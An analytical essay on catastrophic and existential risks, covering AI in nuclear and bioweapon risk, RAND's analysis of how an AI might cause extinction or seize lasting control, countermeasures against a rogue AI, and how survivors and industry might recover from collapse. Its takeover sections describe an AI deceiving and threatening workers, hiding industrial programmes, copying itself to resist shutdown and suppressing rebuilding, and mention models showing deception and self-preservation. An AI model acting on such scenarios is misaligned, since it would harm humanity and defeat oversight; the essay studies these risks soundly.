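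Few governments seem interested in letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Senior US defence officials have said that a person will always be involved, and China's military AI programmes do not appear to focus on automated launch. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that still had a few human operators. When switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

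Using AI to track submarines could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Nuclear powers deter one another partly because some of their weapons would survive a first strike, including those on submarines, which are hard to find. If cheap underwater drones could follow the submarines, the side with the drones might think it could win by striking first. A government that overestimated its rival's drones might also fire early in a crisis, for fear of losing submarines that were actually safe.

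AI could also make war less likely by analysing sensor data better and exposing false alarms. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in a million, and a warning system detects every one but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 1% of its alarms are then real. If better software cuts false alarms to one day in 100,000, about 9% are real. The danger from false alarms falls by nine-tenths if officers remain as sceptical as before, but it rises if they trust the new system so much that they are more than ten times as likely to act on each alarm.

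Nobody knows which effect would be larger. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and extra safety devices can make a system so complicated that its operators no longer understand how it might fail. AI could help defend command systems against hackers, but Maas and colleagues think it is unclear whether defenders would gain as much as attackers.

AI might also lead a state to fire more warheads or hit more cities, which would put more soot into the air.

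### AI help with biological weapons

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners do the necessary laboratory work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. Some of the 153 novices in the trial had help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a drop of nine percentage points in the success rate to a rise of six, which would have nearly doubled it. The result is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but we can infer little from it about how much a newer model could help a trained biologist who lacked one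 skill.

AI developers also assess whether their models have crossed thresholds for giving dangerous help with biology. Their 2026 findings cover newer models than the trial did, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own products. The threshold for helping someone cause harm with a known disease also differs from the threshold for helping them design a new disease.

Neither kind of evidence shows whether anyone could make a pathogen that killed nearly everyone. If AI doubled the number of groups able to attempt an attack, it might roughly double the chance of one, but isolated communities would be no easier to infect. The same AI models might also help laboratories detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. AI could make irreversible harm more likely if it helped someone create an organism that stayed in the environment, such as mirror bacteria.

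### Whether an AI could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, reasoning that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove the hypothesis.

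Vermeer's team examined three methods an AI might use to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

| Method | What the AI would have to do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Take part in launch decisions, deceive leaders or seize control of weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Make and spread diseases, then reach isolated survivors | Extinction possible, but its likelihood unknown |
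| Heating the planet | Organise the secret mass production of powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but the role of AI unclear |

Vermeer argues that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all usable farmland, and burning cities would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

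He is more worried about disease. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave survivors, but he thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The full report is more cautious. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but they could not rule it out. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the people who maintained its power supply were dying.

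Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The heat would last far longer than a nuclear winter, and the AI would not need to do anything more after releasing the gases.

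Keeping the work secret would be very difficult. If 100 factories each made 100,000 tonnes a year, they would need 30 years to make 300 million tonnes. For all that time, the AI would have to hide the factories' purpose from their workers and from international monitors.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
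2. Control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from them.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They believe the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. But the same advances in planning and robotics could both give an AI control over physical systems and let it operate without human workers, so it would be a mistake to assign a small probability to each requirement and multiply them as if they were independent.

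The first requirement is the most debatable. Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident, because each would take a long and carefully hidden effort. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe does not require an intention to harm anyone. A system might seek resources and resist being switched off because both would help it finish some other task. If that task required a huge industrial programme that people would oppose, the AI would have a reason to hide the programme even if killing them was not one of its goals. This argument weakens the claim that only a system designed or determined to kill everyone could cause extinction, though such a system would still need the other three abilities.

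An AI could also combine methods. The RAND researchers note that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. Even if enough people survived for the population to recover, they might be too weak to survive the next natural disaster.

Critics object that the study considers only three methods, while an AI much more intelligent than people might find others. There is no good way to estimate the danger of a method nobody has thought of. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply in a later article, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of physics, computation and information theory. Those limits rule out unlimited power but not catastrophe, since mirror bacteria and powerful greenhouse gases would break no law of physics.

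### An adversary that stays

Critics also argue that an AI would not have to kill everyone in a single campaign. It could take control first and act against people later, repeatedly and without hurry. Taking control may require relatively few deaths. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered soon after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150.

If repeated attacks each killed 90% of the people still alive, six would reduce eight billion people to 8,000, and ten would leave fewer than one on average. A real campaign would probably become less effective over time, because those who survived the first attacks would tend to be the most remote or best hidden, and so harder to find.

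The RAND study did consider follow-up attacks, which is partly why it says the AI would have to keep running without people. So the disagreement is mainly about how hard it would be for an AI to reach a position where it could take its time attacking. If it had secure control, its own power supply and robots to do its repairs, the critics would probably be right that humanity would not be safe just because one attack failed. But their argument doesn't show that an AI could reach that position.

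The German occupation that followed the bombing of Rotterdam ended after five years because armies from outside defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside armies to defeat it.

AI differs in kind from nuclear and biological weapons because it could watch for signs of recovery and stop survivors from rebuilding. Soot from a nuclear war falls out of the sky, and most epidemics run out of people to infect. Neither responds when survivors start to rebuild.

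Suppose that, after an ordinary collapse, each serious attempt to restore industry has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Now suppose that an AI stops 99 out of every 100 attempts that would have succeeded. Each attempt then has only a 0.3% chance, and the chance that any of the ten succeeds is

1 − 0.997^10 ≈ 3%

Ten attempts at recovery protect well against bad luck, because one region may succeed where another has failed, but they protect much less against an opponent that can interfere with all of them.

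Preventing recovery might also be much easier than exterminating everyone. Instead of having to find every village, the AI could leave farmers alone and intervene only when someone rebuilt a power station or a radio network, both of which are hard to hide. An AI too weak to cause extinction might therefore still be able to make a collapse permanent.

The AI would have to stay in control for a very long time. If its control had a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it would last 1,000 years on average and have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A thousand years of this would be terrible for the people living through it, but humanity could still recover afterwards. The loss would be permanent only if the yearly chance of the AI losing control were close to zero, or if the AI did something irreversible while it was in charge.

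An AI might achieve such a low rate more easily than a human government. Dictators die, and their successors often fight over power. Software does not age, and copies in many places could survive the loss of any one machine. But machines wear out, copies might develop different goals, and rival AI systems might attack one another. Nobody has seen a system of this kind last even a decade, so any figure for its yearly chance of failure is a guess.

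### Losing control without mass death

An AI could also cause permanent loss without a collapse, by disempowering people. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way of regaining it. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in the journal *Science*, lists "an irreversible loss of human control" among the risks of systems that act and pursue goals on their own.

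An AI could seize power by taking over key systems and using threats or force to keep them. People could also lose control gradually, possibly without an attack. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, people hand important decisions to AI, their own influence weakens, and they then lose the means of taking those decisions back.

A country might let an AI run its electricity grid. At first, engineers would check its decisions and could run the grid themselves. If 5% of the remaining engineers left each year and nobody trained replacements, only about a fifth would be left after 30 years. The government might still have a legal right to switch off the AI, but doing so would cause a blackout. The country could recover its independence by training new engineers. It would lose that option only if the training colleges had also lost their teachers without replacing them, or if the AI controlled whether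 the colleges could reopen.

Handing over decisions is therefore not enough to cause permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may still have the authority to overrule the AI, another system to use in its place, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They summarise the wider problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

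Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the capacity of people and institutions to understand, restrict and stop them. The equation is only shorthand, because the two quantities have no common unit. Even if the gap between them is growing, people may still have enough control to prevent a disaster.

Whether a gradual handover of control to AI involves a weapon is debatable, since no one has attacked people who give up control willingly over decades. The handover is still relevant to AI weapons because a sudden seizure of power could have the same outcome, and people who already depended on AI would find a seizure harder to resist.

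Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI did with its power. Suppose the human future is worth 100 before the AI takes control. If the AI lets people live well but permanently prevents them from choosing their own course, someone might value that future at 60. Under the test Greaves proposes, with a threshold of 50%, this 40% loss would not count as existential. Someone who thinks self-government makes up most of the future's value might put it at 20, an 80% loss, which would count. If the AI kept people in misery, almost everyone would call the result existential.

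### Whether people could take control back

The most concrete objection to a lasting AI takeover is that AI depends on people to run the mines, factories and power stations that supply its data centres with electricity, cooling and new parts. The RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable, write that if enough people died, the systems AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that caused a collapse before it could replace those workers would probably destroy itself too.

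Robots could weaken this objection. RAND has warned that there may one day be millions of robots that hostile AI systems could take over through a software update. But attacking people is much easier than doing all the work they do. A robot that can carry a weapon through a warehouse may be unable to repair a turbine, and the robots would need spare parts. To survive indefinitely without people, an AI would need machines that could do every necessary job, including making more machines.

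This dependence protects people better against extinction than against disempowerment. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive and under its control. The workers would have some power over it, since they could strike and refuse to maintain its power stations. But a strike works only if enough workers join, and the AI might prevent that by paying some and deceiving or threatening others.

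People might also try to switch off the AI or replace it. This would be harder than switching off one computer, because current models already run in several data centres, as Vox points out, and a rogue system could try to copy itself to others. Removing it might require shutting down much of the internet.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three emergency measures that a government might take alone at short notice. The government could shut down the global internet, use specialised AI tools against the rogue system, or explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable, and they could cause catastrophic damage of their own.

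Stopping an AI before it gained control would be better, but this depends on recognising the danger in time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which abilities would lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Researchers have seen early signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models, and models may also behave differently during testing. Planning for an emergency has begun, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

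Another approach is to protect the systems an AI would attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater worked on a RAND report about whether practical safeguards could defend critical infrastructure against a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to that work, points out that successful defences would protect people both from an AI that nobody controlled and from a company or government using an obedient AI to seize power. Even AI models that anyone could download would then no longer be an existential danger. These benefits are a good reason to try, but they are not evidence that the defences would work.

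In 2026 AI agents gained access to real computer systems without authorisation. These incidents make the first step of an AI takeover more credible, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a takeover could last. Keeping control would involve tasks very different from breaking into a computer system, such as running a power station without staff or resisting governments' attempts to take control back.

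Replacing a hostile AI with another AI would not necessarily restore human control. If people could no longer run their power grids, factories and armies without AI, they would regain control only if they could trust the replacement or remove it later.

The most drastic remedies might restore human control by destroying the industry that both people and AI depend on. An electromagnetic pulse that disabled enough of the rogue system's computers could also disable the power grids that cities rely on for water and food. If enough people survived, they could then rebuild without an adversary.

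## Whether enough people would survive a collapse

After a collapse that killed billions of people, humanity would die out only if every group of survivors failed. Rodriguez argued in 2020 that they probably would not all fail within a generation. She may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, according to the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). But she called her work a first step and spent only about an hour on some parts of it, including whether a small population would survive droughts, storms and disease.

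### Three cases

Rodriguez worked through three catastrophes of rising severity.

| Killed at first | Other damage | Left alive at first | How many she expects to last | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate, as in a pandemic | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling, as after a nuclear war | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
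| 99.99% | Wrecked infrastructure and cooling, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

The first case looks so grim because Rodriguez assumes, for the sake of argument, that civilisation collapses. Billions of people would then fight over the remaining food. She expects most of the fighting to stop once so many people had died that the land could feed the survivors.

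She thinks extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. This is her best guess and doesn't come from a model. The lower figure is a millionth of today's population.

Some readers of her article thought she was too pessimistic. One took "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 1% to 10%, and thought that was too high for the second case. About 800 million people were alive in 1750, and farmers have since learned to grow far more on the same land.

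### Leftover food and the skills to replace it

Much of Rodriguez's optimism rests on what Lewis Dartnell calls the grace period, when survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Its length depends on how many people survive. One reader estimated that the world has about three months' food in store just before the northern harvest. Three months' food for eight billion people would last four billion for six months and 800 million for two and a half years. Rodriguez assumes that a nuclear war would destroy about 55% of supplies, which would leave 800 million survivors with food for a little over a year.

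Her figure was much lower when Wiblin and Harris published their interview. She said that if half of humanity died, grain reserves would last the survivors only a week or two. At that rate, 800 million people would have enough for five to ten weeks, far too little to wait out a nuclear winter. The difference between the two estimates matters much less with 800,000 survivors, because most of the food would spoil before they could eat it. Neither estimate includes the world's billion or so cattle, which would add to the supply if people could slaughter them and preserve the meat.

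Other supplies might run out sooner than she assumed. She put petrol's shelf life at five years, but a reader put it at three to six months.

Rodriguez gives several examples, taken from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, of people who failed to learn survival skills in time. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived by hunting seals through holes in the ice. In Australia, members of the Burke and Wills expedition ate nardoo, a local plant that slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless prepared correctly. These explorers were fit, trained and well supplied, but they lacked knowledge that local people had built up over generations.

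Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books. She checked a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved the explorers and found nearly all of them, or close substitutes. But catching a seal while starving is much harder than reading how to find its breathing hole.

Subsistence farmers are a better reason for optimism, because they already feed themselves. If half of the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers died, and only a tenth of the rest still had their land, tools and seed, 50 to 100 million people could still farm without a handbook. *No Place to Hide?* reports that farms which use little fertiliser or pesticide should keep up their harvests after industry fails. A nuclear winter would be harder on these farmers, because they know how to farm in a particular climate. If the rains failed and the fields froze in summer, they might be nearly as helpless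 as the explorers.

People would also have to cooperate. Sociologists find that violence and looting are uncommon after earthquakes and hurricanes, but the victims of those disasters can expect outside help. Rodriguez thinks groups would stop fighting when there was enough food for everyone. One reader objected that people also fight for revenge, and another that they attack because they fear being attacked first.

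### How many people a population needs

The minimum viable population is the smallest group of people that can be expected to persist and grow. Biologists have to choose how long the group should last and how certain they want to be, which is one reason their figures differ so much.

A small population is at risk from inbreeding. When relatives have children together, the children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Genetic variation also disappears by chance, because some people have no children and others pass on only half of their genes. In the standard model, the share of variation left after t generations is

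(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))^t

The effective population size, Nₑ, is the number of people in an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. A population with an Nₑ of 50 loses 1% of its variation per generation and still has about 90% after ten generations. If Nₑ is 10, only about 60% is left after ten generations.

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep enough variation to adapt in the long term. A population is usually larger than its effective size, partly because some adults have many more children than others. *We’re sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014) reports that populations are on average five to ten times their effective size, so Franklin's thresholds correspond to about 250–500 and 2,500–5,000 individuals. *Spatio‐Temporal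 Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, reports that some biologists want to double both of his numbers, while others think they are high enough.

Other researchers have estimated how many animals a species needs to survive bad years as well as inbreeding. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw simulated 1,198 species in *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated*. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook combined published estimates for 212 species in *Minimum viable population size*. David Reed and colleagues studied 102 vertebrate populations, and *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* summarises their results.

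| Estimate | What it covers | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | Enough genetic diversity for people to repopulate the Earth | 100–1,000 |
| Franklin, short term | Avoiding harmful inbreeding | About 250–500 |
| Brook and colleagues | 90% chance of lasting 100 years, median species | 1,377 |
| Franklin, long term | Keeping the ability to adapt | About 2,500–5,000 |
| Traill and colleagues | Median of standardised estimates | 4,169 |
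| Reed and colleagues | Median vertebrate population | 5,816 adults |

The animal figures are a rough guide at best, since animals cannot store grain or dig wells. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* simulated human populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 people. When inbreeding was assumed to be as harmful as it is in modern humans, only populations that started with 50 people were at risk from inbreeding and random variation. But the researchers ran each simulation only ten times, and a population with a 5% chance of dying out would survive all ten runs about 60% of the time.

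Populations have recovered from very small numbers. Rodriguez points out that the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly. This is good evidence that a small group can survive inbreeding, but weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone after a collapse, because the Ashkenazi founders lived within a much larger society that grew food and traded.

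The exact threshold would hardly matter if 800 million people survived, but it could matter a great deal if only 800,000 did, scattered in 80,000 bands of ten. Spread evenly over the Earth's land outside Antarctica, each band would have about 1,700 square kilometres, a square roughly 40 kilometres across. Its neighbours would be two or three days' walk away, if no sea or mountain range lay between them. Rodriguez expects many bands to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, or to find one another with fires and radios. Fear of infection might keep them apart, but she doubts that thousands of bands would all avoid strangers for a generation.

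### The argument from many groups

Rodriguez shows how unlikely extinction can be even when each group is almost certainly doomed. If n groups each have a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

qⁿ

If a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, about eight million would survive. If they lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99^80, or about 45%.

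A group of 100,000 should have a much better chance than one of 10,000, since it has more skills and can lose more people before dying out. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that smaller groups are safer. Rodriguez thinks a 99% failure rate is far too pessimistic for the larger groups. The result is very sensitive to this rate. Lowering it to 90% cuts the risk that all 80 groups fail from 45% to about 1 in 4,600.

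The same reasoning helps explain her turning point. If 80,000 survivors lived in 16 groups of 5,000, extinction would be more likely than not only if each group had at least a 96% chance of failing. With 8,000 survivors in two groups of 4,000, a 71% chance would be enough. With fewer than 8,000, there would be hardly any separate groups left to provide protection.

### When the groups fail together

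Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. A flood or a contaminated well affects one valley, but a nuclear winter affects whole continents, and an organism that spreads everywhere could threaten them all. If there is a chance c that some common cause kills every group, the formula becomes

P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

The table uses a 99% failure rate for each group and compares full independence with a 5% chance of a common cause.

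| Number of groups | Extinction risk if independent | Extinction risk with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 93% |
| 80 | 45% | 48% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 8,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

Adding more groups cannot reduce the risk below 5%, so the risk is about the same with 800 groups as with 800,000. The common cause accounts for a small part of the risk when there are 80 groups and almost all of it when there are 800.

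A common cause can greatly raise the risk of extinction even if it wouldn't kill everyone. For example, there might be a 10% chance of an unusually harsh world in which each of the 800 groups has a 99.9% chance of failing, and a 90% chance of a milder one in which each has a 98.9% chance. The average failure rate is still 99%, but the risk of extinction is about 4.5%, or about 140 times the risk in the original calculation. Nearly all of that risk comes from the harsh world.

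We have little evidence about how closely groups of survivors would be linked. Rodriguez argues that distance would separate them and that a shortage of transport would stop diseases spreading. But she thinks the danger would be much greater if only a small part of the world remained habitable. If all the survivors of a nuclear war were in Australia, for example, one group might use leftover nuclear weapons against another without realising that the fallout could make the whole area uninhabitable.

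### Islands and other refuges

Islands are the places most likely to escape a disaster that strikes many places at once. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson looked for islands that could withstand a sudden loss of sunlight. *No Place to Hide?* reports that they found the best prospects in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland.

A severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5°C and reduce its crop yields by 8% to 61%, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply during a nuclear winter catastrophe*. With 3°C of cooling, wheat in one of its main farming regions would ripen about 40 days late, and grain might not ripen at all in the far south. Farmers could switch to frost-tolerant crops if they had enough seed.

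Islands can also keep out disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic they had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Boyd and Wilson discuss this evidence in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, but add that even the best candidates for refuges have weaknesses. COVID-19 was a mild test, because ships still brought food, fuel and medicine while the borders were closed to travellers. Some threats could also arrive without a ship, such as the diseases carried by birds that Turchin and Green mention in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*.

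Some smaller islands might cope well without imports. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow more food than they need, and *No Place to Hide?* suggests that people there could maintain traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe. The islands have too little industry to sustain a modern society, which would hinder rebuilding rather than survival.

People could also build refuges, for example underground. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) argues that these should be isolated, self-sufficient and able to operate without anything from the Earth's surface. Food and waste are the main difficulties. A bunker might protect 50 people from soot and disease, but they would probably need to find other survivors afterwards to avoid severe inbreeding.

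Much of the work on island refuges comes from a small group of researchers who focus on Australia and New Zealand. Other places may be just as safe, which would help, because several unconnected refuges are better than one very good one.

### Food without normal sunlight

People might not have to depend on ordinary farming during a nuclear winter. Seaweed could grow in parts of the Pacific, some fungi grow on wood, and factories can use natural gas to feed edible microbes. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examined combinations of such foods and found that adequate diets looked technically achievable, even in the worst food catastrophes. None of the diets had a life-threatening deficiency.

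This finding assumes that governments respond effectively and that producers expand output quickly. Making protein from natural gas requires factories, pipelines and electricity, which by definition would hardly be working after a collapse. The research is therefore better evidence that people could prevent a famine from becoming a collapse than that they could feed themselves after one. Seaweed and fungi need less equipment, but people would still need to know how to grow them in large quantities.

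Trade would also matter in a nuclear winter. Cold-tolerant crops would be most useful in the tropics but mostly grow far from them, so someone would have to ship the seed. Fish catches would probably fall in most places, but a small population with boats could still live well on a reduced catch.

Survival could depend as much on how people divided the food as on how much they had. In a comment on Ladish (2020), *Update on civilizational collapse research*, David Denkenberger, who studies emergency foods, suggested that existing stocks could carry about 10% of people through a nuclear winter in which farming failed completely, if they were perfectly protected. If the food supply fell by 70%, sharing it equally might kill everyone. The world now supplies roughly 2,900 calories per person per day, so a 70% fall would leave about 870 each, too little to live on for long. The same food could support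 about four people in ten at 2,100 calories each.

After a collapse, food would stay unevenly distributed because some regions could grow it and others couldn't. This would kill many people, but it also makes it less likely that everyone would starve at once.

### Why combined weapons are more dangerous

A refuge that protects people from one weapon may not protect them from another. Two attacks that would each kill 90% of the world's 8 billion people on their own could therefore leave very different numbers alive. If both spare the same people, 800 million survive. If the second kills 90% of those the first spared, 80 million survive. If it kills everyone the first spared, nobody survives. Each attack's death toll alone is not enough to predict how many people would survive both.

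One attack can also weaken the defences against another. An island might escape a pandemic by closing its borders, or get through a nuclear winter by importing fuel and seed. If both happened together, the ships bringing those supplies might also bring the disease. *No Place to Hide?* gives the related example of a pandemic that follows a nuclear war, when hunger and injury have already weakened people.

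Ten islands might each have an 80% chance of surviving a nuclear winter and an 80% chance of surviving a pandemic. If their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten to just one of these disasters would be about 1 in 10 million. With both disasters, each island's chance of survival would be 64%, and the risk of losing all ten would be about 1 in 27,000. If the nuclear winter also halved each island's chance of keeping the disease out, its chance of survival would fall to 32%, and the risk of losing all ten would rise to about 1 in 47. Any shared cause of failure would raise that risk further.

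Rodriguez finds it hard to see how a pathogen could reach everyone when few people can move far, so a war that stopped most travel might protect distant communities from a disease released later. It would not protect them from a disease that had already spread silently around the world before the war.

In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but AI weapons could deliberately search for people who had survived nuclear winter or a pandemic. If one system directed the search everywhere, having many groups of survivors would not protect against it, because they would all face the same threat.

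One reader of Rodriguez's article thought most of the extinction risk from war came from a future conflict with millions of nuclear weapons, many pathogens and billions of drones hunting survivors, even in bunkers. No country has anything like that today. Her third case, which leaves 800,000 people alive, includes nuclear and biological weapons but not an enemy that keeps hunting the survivors.

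## Whether industrial civilisation would be rebuilt

Even if enough people survived a collapse, their descendants might never rebuild industry. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave our species alive but permanently unable to rebuild. For the loss to be permanent, some obstacle would have to stop every group of survivors and their descendants from rebuilding for as long as people existed.

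Writers have proposed four main obstacles to rebuilding industry. Industry may have been a lucky accident, people have already used up much of the fuel and ore that was easiest to reach, the climate may become worse for farming, and the survivors' descendants may forget how things work. Rodriguez discussed all four in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020. She published it in 2022 with a warning that it was incomplete, no longer reflected her views, and was probably substantially wrong in places. She assumed a pessimistic case in which people lose even farming and go back to hunting and gathering.

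### Whether industry was a lucky accident

After the last glacial period ended around 11,700 years ago, farming began independently in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years. The leading explanation is that people could domesticate plants only once the climate was mild and stable. This suggests that people would take up farming again wherever the climate allowed it. Industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there.

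In a 2019 talk, Karim Jebari argued from this contrast that after a collapse we could expect farming to return but would have little reason to expect industry to. China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients of an industrial revolution, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, but neither had one. Britain may therefore also have needed luck to industrialise.

Industry may have arisen only once because it spread too fast for anyone to invent it a second time. By the eighteenth century, trade linked most of the world, and British methods reached other countries within decades. If the first farmers had been able to spread their methods around the world in a century, farming would also appear to have a single origin. If so, industry's single origin is very weak evidence of how rare the right conditions are.

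Historians also disagree about how close earlier societies came. Rodriguez compares three cases.

| Society | Signs of industrial growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, first century BCE to first century CE | Rising population, more coal mining, long-distance trade, demand for consumer goods, property rights | No industrial revolution |
| China under the Northern Song, 960–1127 | Printing, blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines, ships carrying up to 600 tons | Growth stalled by the mid-thirteenth century |
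| Britain, eighteenth century | Cheap coal, wealth from colonies, high wages, a culture of invention | Industrial revolution |

Some scholars think a growing market of people who could afford consumer goods was enough for a society to industrialise. In their view, Rome and Song China came close and failed through bad luck. Others think industry also required abundant natural resources, which only an empire could gather. A third group thinks it also required institutions and a culture that rewarded invention, a combination that may have been very rare.

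Even the causes of Britain's industrialisation are disputed. On one account, the Black Death made workers scarce and wages high, which gave employers a reason to replace people with machines. But the plague also struck European countries that did not industrialise first, and one study of English wages and rents found that the wage gains faded within a century.

Rodriguez tried to put numbers on this uncertainty. She assumed that the chance of an industrial revolution is the same every year once farming exists, however long people have already waited. If the average wait is m years, the chance that industry has appeared by year t is

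1 − e^(−t/m)

Her best guess for m, the average wait, is 10,000 years, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. This implies a 5% chance that industry appears within about 500 years and a 95% chance that it appears within about 30,000. She also tried a pessimistic version, which assumes that Britain was very lucky and that only one in ten re-runs of history would have produced industry by now. The average wait is then 90,000 years, with a 90% chance that the actual wait falls between 4,400 and 280,000 years.

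These ranges depend almost entirely on the assumptions, because there has been only one industrial revolution to estimate from. Rodriguez says she set the first version so that half of all re-run histories would have industrialised by now. But an average wait of 10,000 years gives a 63% chance of industrialising within 10,000 years, and a 50% chance would require an average wait of about 14,400 years. That mismatch is small compared with the ninefold gap between her two versions.

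The model also applies to people who have never heard of industry. Inventions often came late because nobody had thought of them, not because people lacked the tools. Europeans took up the wheelbarrow long after they could have built one. As Dartnell told 80,000 Hours, the Romans could have made a microscope if they had known how. Survivors would know that engines and electric light were possible, and would probably have broken ones to study. After a collapse in which people forgot nearly everything, luck could explain a long delay in rebuilding industry, but it is a weak explanation for never rebuilding it.

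### Fuel and metal

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools. Generations after a collapse would find much less of it. Oil would be even harder to get because, Dartnell says, people have already extracted what was easy to reach. Survivors might find some in refinery storage tanks, if it had not leaked or burned.

He is more hopeful about coal, since plenty remains near the surface in countries such as China and Russia. Rodriguez cites the North Antelope Rochelle Mine, a surface mine in the United States that produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That was twice Britain's whole output in 1850, when its industrial revolution was already a century old. But survivors might not be able to dig coal at that rate, because the mine relies on enormous machines. Its coal would also be of little use to people on another continent until they had ships and railways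 to carry it.

The later a collapse happened, the less coal would be left to rebuild with. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher William MacAskill treats this as an important reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon in *What We Owe the Future*. Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but she is much less sure about recovery from repeated collapses.

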